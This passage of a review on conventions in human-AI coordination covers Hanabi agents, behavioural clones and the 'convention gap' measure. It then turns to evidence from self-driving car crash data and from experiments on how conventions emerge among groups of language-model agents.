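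In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning beat every method that learned from the 1,858 released games, although it uses no human data. A best response to a clone of the full dataset scored higher, and almost matched the proxies' score with each other. Human data therefore helps in Hanabi, but existing methods need a lot of it. Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents needed only 20 observations to learn one convention, but Hanabi players use many conventions, and a small dataset may contain few examples of the rarer ones.

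The benchmark also measures how well each agent predicts people's moves in unseen games. Among the methods limited to the released two-player games, the clone predicted moves best but got the lowest score with the proxies. BR-BC, which learns to play well with a clone without having to act like one, was one of the worst predictors but had the second-highest score.

### How human the proxies are

Dizdarević and colleagues made the proxies by training clones of the full two-player dataset further through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. Before this extra training, the clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with their own copies, which made them unreliable test partners. The extra training cut the share of lost games to 0.1% or less.

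This makes the benchmark partly circular. It is meant to test whether agents follow human conventions, but the partners were themselves trained by self-play with a human anchor. Such training can replace a human convention if the penalty is too weak, as in the road-side game. An agent could then lose points for following a human convention that the proxies no longer follow.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The two-player proxies played well with the original clones and gave hints roughly as often as people did. Their most probable move matched the human one 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than for the clones they started from. They also had roughly as much information as people did about the cards they played. These checks make a wholesale change of conventions unlikely, but they could easily miss the loss of a convention that matters in one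 play out of a hundred. The team says the proxies still need testing in games with people.

### Measuring conventions card by card

A low score with a new partner can show that something went wrong, but not which convention was missing. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. For each card that a player plays, they calculate the probability that it would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They average these probabilities and subtract the actual failure rate:

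convention gap = (1/N) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. The player then counts the copies that are not yet visible:

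| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. The gap is positive if players who choose such cards succeed more than 37.5% of the time.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have seen in the game, and their partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold but the gap doesn't approach zero, the partner's choices carried extra information. That information need not come from an agreed code, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

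| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents were cautious. About 82% of their plays were literally certain to succeed, so the gap on those plays was zero whatever the partner meant.

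The difference between the two human groups is harder to interpret because the groups were made up of different people. The human pairs came from hanab.live, where the community teaches its conventions. The games with AI partners came from an earlier experiment in which two participants made 53% of the human plays. Giving every participant equal weight lowers that gap slightly, to +14.6.

A better comparison is between the three AI partners in that experiment, which randomly assigned one to each game. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer gives informative hints without reasoning about intent. The cards that people played had a similar literal risk with all three partners, between 38% and 41%, but the cards failed 14% of the time with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. The difference between Outer and the other two also appeared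 among people who had played with both kinds of partner.

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than Full's or Intentional's. But when people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, they failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two. People may have taken a hint to mean "play this card", which fits the hints Full and Intentional give but not Outer's. The data can't confirm this, because people could also have learned each partner's habits during play.

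People did worst with cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs such cards failed 22% of the time, far less than the predicted 69%. With AI partners they failed 84% of the time, more than the predicted 72%.

### A convention the agents hardly use

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the same measure to compare people with off-belief agents. The gap rises from +1.6 points at level 1, which takes hints literally, to +21.7 at level 5, compared with +26.2 in human pairs. Level 5 agents therefore rely less on conventions than these people do, yet they score higher, averaging 24.16 with their own copies against 18.52 in the human games.

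Much of what the agents learn matches human practice. At level 5, 40% of the cards they play are ones their partner has just hinted by colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so 41% of these plays would fail if the hint conveyed only colour, but only 0.8% do. People also treat a colour hint as an instruction to play, and the gap between these two failure rates is almost the same for them (40.9 percentage points, compared with 40.3 for the agents). Off-belief learning reached this convention without human data, which may help explain its high score with the human proxies.

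One human convention is nearly absent from the agents' play. In a *finesse*, a player hints at one card to make the partner play a different one, whose position in the hand the two have agreed on beforehand. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in the human games that fit this pattern, in which a player received a colour hint about one card and played another that had received no hints. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did. Plays that follow a colour hint about another card, including finesses, make up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of level 5's. When level 5 does make such plays, the gap between its expected and actual failure rates is much smaller.

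More levels might not help. At each level, the agent interprets a hint as if the policy one level below had chosen it. If that policy never uses a hint about one card to recommend another, the agent has little reason to read hints that way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that this kind of training may be unable to produce the convention.

Using more conventions isn't always an advantage. When level 5 plays with level 1, it still tends to take colour hints as instructions, although level 1 doesn't intend them that way. Its failure rate on those plays rises from about 1% to 13%. The pair averages 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level-1 agents score together.

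The effect of a missing convention on the score is also hard to measure. When the researchers stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, its average score fell by 2.0 points, partly because it played many of those cards a turn later. Forbidding it to play any card known only by colour lowered the average by 5.8 points. They couldn't measure the finesse in this way because the agents use it too rarely.

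### What clones keep

If cloning loses rare conventions, a benchmark whose partners began as clones might lose them too. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the human games released for the coordination challenge, and a control clone on the same amount of level-5 play. When playing with copies of itself, the human clone lost all its lives in every game, and the control did so in 97% of games. The researchers therefore tested each clone with level 5 as its partner.

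The human clone had learned the common rule about colour hints. When it played its newest card straight after such a hint, its gap was +59.9, similar to level 5's. On plays that followed a colour hint about another card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time, more often than the literal prediction. Such plays make up only about 1% of the training data.

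The choice of partner weakens this evidence. Level 5 rarely uses hints as finesses, so a person who read its hints that way would also have failed. The control clone had a gap of +2.6 on untouched newest cards with the same partner, which suggests that the partner alone doesn't explain the human clone's failures. But the control had learned from level 5's games, so it knew how this partner behaves. Testing the human clone with a partner that does use the finesse would show whether the clone lost the convention or kept it and failed because level 5 rarely uses it.

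Clones of level 5 reproduced its pattern of conventions more closely when trained on more games, with correlations of 0.84 for 1,858 games, 0.92 for 5,000 and 0.97 for 20,000. The challenge's proxies learned from far more games than the human clone did, and then trained further by self-play. Fukushima and Puphal didn't test these proxies, so they may still use the finesse.

### Conventions in writing

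The Hanabi community has written down the finesse, so players don't have to work it out from recordings. In the hanab.live games, even pairs of near-strangers had a convention gap of +22.1, not far below the +26.6 of pairs who had played together five or more times. This suggests that people arrive already knowing a shared system.

Chirra and colleagues gave such written rules to their coding agents. Each agent, a language model, had up to two hours to write a program and improve it in test games. The finished program then played on its own. In one condition, the agents also received the documentation for Level 1 of the H-group conventions, with worked examples.

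They tested the programs with Will-Hanabi, a community-made bot set to follow the Level 1 conventions, and with two of the coordination challenge's proxies. The hybrid agents in the table are neural networks trained with help from these programs.

| Agent | Will-Hanabi, no text | Will-Hanabi, with text | Proxies, no text | Proxies, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
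| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 5.19 | – | 19.70 | – |
| Hybrid, using Astra's programs | – | 21.97 | – | 21.75 |
| Hybrid, using Fable's programs | – | 21.69 | – | 20.98 |

The text made a large difference with Will-Hanabi. Off-belief learning did well with the proxies but scored only 5.19 with this bot, so success with one partner that follows human conventions doesn't guarantee success with another. The programs also used the finesse when given the text.

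When the models played with the proxies, the text raised two models' scores slightly and lowered the other two models' scores. The text may not have helped more because hanab.live players mix many techniques, so Level 1 is too small a part of what the proxies learned. The models also knew much of the text already, earning 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall the Level 1 conventions. Their scores without the text therefore don't show what an agent can do without human knowledge.

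The programs scored lower with copies of themselves than the best neural networks do, probably because it is hard to write code that tracks all the information revealed in a long game. Chirra and colleagues made the hybrid agents by training networks in self-play with an added reward for matching the program's actions. This objective resembles that of observationally augmented self-play, but the program can supply an action in any state the agents reach, including states that no recording covers. The hybrids scored about 24.3 with copies of themselves and had the highest scores with both kinds of test partner.

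Written instructions can also help people adapt to an agent. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used different instructions to train Hanabi agents in two strategies that people commonly use. People coordinated much better with an agent when they knew its instructions.

A written rule can thus partly replace demonstrations in selecting an equilibrium. One sentence can identify the group's convention when the recordings mix several, or when it appears in only a few of a hundred recordings. It can also cover what to do when somebody breaks the rule.

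However, Chirra and colleagues didn't test their agents with people. Will-Hanabi follows the same conventions as the text, so a high score with it mainly shows that an agent turned the text into a correct program. People may know only part of the written system, or depart from it out of habit. Many conventions have never been written down, and an agent would still need recordings to learn those.

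## What a mismatch of conventions does to safety

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems can fail, uses the term *miscoordination* for cases where agents share a clear goal but their actions don't fit together. The survey predicts that such failures will become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except in situations that leave no time to communicate. Many traffic encounters are of this kind.

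### Competent alone, unsafe together

The survey includes a small experiment on making way for emergency vehicles. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US rule of pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action for its own car. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untuned models failed in 2 of 40. Two models tuned to the same country's rule would have been a better comparison, because fine-tuning may have made the models worse in other ways. But the difference is large, and each rule works well where everybody follows it.

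Testing an agent with copies of itself can't reveal a mismatch of conventions, since two cars that both pull to the right will let an ambulance through every time. The Tartu policy, for example, had no collisions with its copies at junctions. In simulation, researchers have found that mismatched agents fail in ways that copies of one agent do not.

Tests of individual skill can miss the problem too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 runs in which the driving system Autoware.Universe followed another car. The system passed with no collisions, but it stayed more than three seconds behind in every run and stopped at least 7.4 m short of the car ahead. The assessment classes these gaps as "Ultra-Conservative". They protect the car in front, but drivers behind may not expect them, and drivers alongside may pull into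 them. Because the assessment scores caution separately from competence, a developer can at least see that the system is unusual.

### Too little time to adapt

On a road, people may have no time to work around an unfamiliar partner. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, close a gap of 50 m in 1.8 seconds. If one driver could announce a move and the other could follow, the choice of convention wouldn't matter, since neither has a reason to lie. But drivers mostly announce their moves by how they drive. Barry Brown, who leads a Stockholm University research project on self-driving cars, says that people speed up or slow down to show their intentions and that computers struggle to understand this. When a car slows down for some other reason, other drivers can mistake that for a signal.

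People may also learn to exploit an agent that responds badly to rule-breakers. So far, researchers have measured exploitation of cloned policies only in games such as Connect4.

The closest evidence from roads concerns cautious automated cars, not policies learned from human demonstrations. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment with cars that only appeared to drive themselves. The experiment found that people might exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Other researchers cited in the paper doubt this and argue that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology.

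### Rear-end crashes

If self-driving cars stop where other drivers don't expect it, those drivers should rear-end them more often. Early test data fit this prediction. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, examined California's crash reports from 2014 to 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers in a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,500 people.

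Much of the gap may come from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, human drivers had a rate of 7.6 and Waymo's test cars had a rate of 10.4, with overlapping margins of error. Cruise tested mostly in central San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6, but Goodall had no good human baseline for streets that dense.

The comparison between stopped and moving cars is more revealing. The table gives rear-end hits per million miles.

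| | Test cars | People, urban areas | People, business areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit while stopped | 8.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Hit while moving | 8.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Only the differences for stopped cars are statistically significant. Goodall concludes that if the cars' behaviour contributes to these crashes, the likely cause is when and where they stop rather than how hard they brake. Journalists had already suggested that the cars were unusual in stopping completely at stop signs and before turning right on a red light. That would be a mismatch of conventions in which the car obeys the law and the driver behind expects it not to. Goodall couldn't test this explanation, because the human data had no crash rates for those manoeuvres. The rates are also per mile, so cars that spend more time standing still would be hit more often while stopped, even if no driver misread them.

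Later data look much better. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, they found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

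The second reduction is unsurprisingly smaller, since a careful car can prevent its own mistakes more easily than other people's. But the same pattern would appear if the car's driving style confused the people behind it. The records can't separate the two explanations, because nobody coded what the other driver had expected. Some crashes clearly have nothing to do with conventions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop and then backed into it twice.

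Goodall counted even contacts without damage, so the two studies can't show whether rear-end crashes have become less common. No one can repeat the calculation for other companies either, because US law doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

### Disputes over who goes first

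Rahmani and colleagues studied recordings of Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. No road has priority there, so drivers have to settle the order among themselves. For each encounter, they calculated how hard the second vehicle might have had to brake to avoid the first. When one human driver crossed after another, the average was 0.53 m/s² in the Waymo recordings and 0.61 in the Lyft recordings. When a human driver crossed after a self-driving car, the averages rose to 0.69 and 0.88. They suggest that people hesitated because they couldn't tell whether the car was yielding. Even the higher averages correspond to gentle braking, and the recordings contain no crashes.

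The researchers also tracked which vehicle was on course to arrive first. With Lyft's cars, people who had been on course to arrive second often went first. With Waymo's cars, the negotiation looked much like one between two people. The researchers conclude that Lyft's caution led people to push in and made its cars brake harder. The evidence for harder braking is weaker, because Lyft's cars needed an average deceleration of 0.65 m/s² when they crossed second, hardly more than the 0.61 m/s² for people in the same recordings.

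The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes research by Brown and two colleagues, who analysed 18 hours of footage that enthusiasts had posted on YouTube. In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slows down and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them and waits for 11 seconds. The family takes this as a sign to cross and steps out just as the car starts moving, then jumps back onto the pavement.

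Either stopping for the family or driving on would have been safe if the car had done it consistently. Here the source does cite a failure to understand social signals as the cause, so the clip is direct evidence that a misunderstanding over yielding can put people in danger. It can't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts chose what to film and post.

### Departing from a custom or breaking a law

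Official investigations have linked self-driving cars' behaviour to injuries, but haven't attributed the injuries to mismatched conventions. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated hard braking by Cruise's cars and found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise's recall notice says the cars may have wrongly predicted the path of a road user following closely, lost sensor precision at short range, or reacted mistakenly to something ahead. In three of the reports that prompted the investigation, a car had braked hard because another road user was approaching fast from behind, and a rear-end collision followed.

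A similar investigation of the robotaxi company Zoox covered four crashes and three injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). In one case, a motorcyclist moved around other traffic and came up quickly behind a Zoox car. According to the file, the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard. A better model of how motorcyclists usually pass might have improved the prediction. But braking hard in front of a close follower would be a mistake under any convention, so these cases look like poor prediction rather than a different equilibrium.

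Other failures involve rules that are not arbitrary, such as the legal duty to obey the police, which applies whatever other drivers do. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where an official directs traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had already banned the cars from its freeways, partly because one had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

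Law and custom can also conflict. A car that stops fully before turning right on red obeys the law but may surprise the driver behind, while one that keeps up with speeding traffic breaks the law but drives as others expect. If crash reports recorded only who broke the law, the car that stopped would appear blameless even if its stops regularly led to collisions.

Reports from real roads don't establish how much harm mismatched conventions cause. They include people driving into stopped cars, drivers hesitating or pushing in, and at least one family in danger, but no official crash analysis described here isolates conventions as a cause. Waymo's low overall crash rate limits how much harm mismatched conventions can be causing in its case, at least in the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied.

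### When the human convention is harmful

A developer who makes an agent follow human conventions will also teach it bad ones, such as habitual speeding. Teoh and colleagues note that average human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can do better than average and still be unsafe. Many of these faults aren't conventions, and an agent can drop them without coordinating with anyone. A driver who puts down a phone, for example, is safer whatever others do. Speeding is harder to judge because the danger may depend on how fast everyone else is going.

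An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose drivers meet in random pairs, and each either keeps to the limit or speeds. The expected harm to each driver is 1 if both keep to the limit, 2 if both speed, and 3 if one does each, because overtaking and sudden braking are the most dangerous. If a share x of drivers keeps to the limit, the average harm is

x² + 6x(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)² = 2 + 2x − 3x².

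When everybody speeds, the average harm is 2. It rises to 2.17 when a tenth of drivers slow down, peaks at 2.33 when a third have, and returns to 2 when two thirds have. Once everybody keeps to the limit, it is 1. The road is therefore safest when everybody slows down, but the first drivers to do so make it more dangerous, including for themselves, which puts them in the same position as an agent that hunts the stag alone.

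The argument for conforming is strongest at the start of this curve, when agents are few and people can't tell what an unusual car will do. Rahmani and colleagues found that Waymo's more human-like cars fitted in more smoothly than Lyft's, but add that by driving like people, Waymo may be giving up some of the safety that automation could provide. The reasons to change are strongest at the end of the curve, because the better convention would halve the harm if everybody adopted it. A fleet that copies people perfectly would keep the worse convention in place, and each new car would make it harder to change.

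Whether individual drivers would follow the agents depends on what they gain by speeding. If they care only about harm, slowing down becomes the better choice once more than a third of the others have slowed down. If the time saved by speeding is worth t in the same units as harm, the threshold is (1 + t)/3. At t = 0.5, half of the others have to slow down first. At t = 2 or more, slowing down is never the better choice. Speeding is then no longer a convention in Lewis's sense, and setting an example won't end it. Only enforcement or a change in the cars could.

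These numbers all depend on the assumption that a mixture of speeds is more dangerous than uniform speeding. If slower cars were safer whatever others did, a developer could simply make its cars drive more slowly. None of the road studies above measured which is more dangerous, and the answer may differ between a motorway and a street with children on it. The example also leaves out pedestrians, who have no say in the drivers' convention but suffer its effects.

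One way to avoid the dangerous middle is for many road users to change together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends research on designing conventions that are easy to recognise, possible to enforce and good for everyone involved. Companies could also agree on how their cars behave. Rahmani and colleagues think some standardisation would help, since people who meet cars from several manufacturers may otherwise misjudge what each car will do, but they don't specify what the standard should be.

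### When agents become numerous

As agents become more common, they may change the convention instead of adapting to it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied this with groups of language models. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few rounds, usually five, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

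Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters always settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at first. In one test with only Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent adopted its partner's last letter 85% of the time if that letter was M and 45% if it was Q. Asymmetries like this added up until the whole group used M, which a developer who tested agents one at a time would not have predicted.

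Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the other one. A simple model shows how such a minority can change the whole group's convention. Ordinary agents remember their last five partners and do what most of them did. If 10% of the population is committed to a new convention, an ordinary agent sees it in most of those five encounters less than 1% of the time, so hardly any agents switch. At 20%, this happens about 6% of the time. Those who switch make the new convention more visible, which leads more agents to switch, until everyone has. The tipping point in this model is about 17%.

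The language models' tipping points varied widely. With one version of Llama 3, a committed group of 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, was enough to move all the others off the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. One model abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. The paper cites a threshold of 25% in experiments with people and estimates of 0.3% to 40% from real societies.

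Below the tipping point, the population stays mixed because the committed agents never switch conventions. If a tenth of the population is committed and the rest don't switch either, 18% of random encounters are mismatches. In the experiment, agents lose a few points for each mismatch. On a road, a minority too small to change the convention could keep causing conflicts indefinitely.

A fleet of self-driving cars resembles a committed minority, since every car runs the same policy and doesn't change it in response to a single encounter. Such a fleet could help end a dangerous habit, but it could also establish a convention that suits one company's cars and that nobody else chose. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers might use the same mechanism to push a group of agents towards a harmful norm.

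It is uncertain how far these results apply to traffic. All the agents in a group ran the same model, any two could meet, and the letters had no meaning or history. Ashery and colleagues say that mixed groups of people and AI agents still need testing. Self-driving cars are also still a very small minority. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars covered about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove, though the share on some streets must have been much higher.

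People could also learn a second convention for self-driving cars and keep their existing one for other traffic, which the letter game didn't allow. Waymo's and Lyft's cars carry conspicuous sensors, so drivers can recognise them and treat them differently. A second convention would reduce mismatches with cars that drivers recognise, but it would also make it easier to push in front of a car that always gives way.
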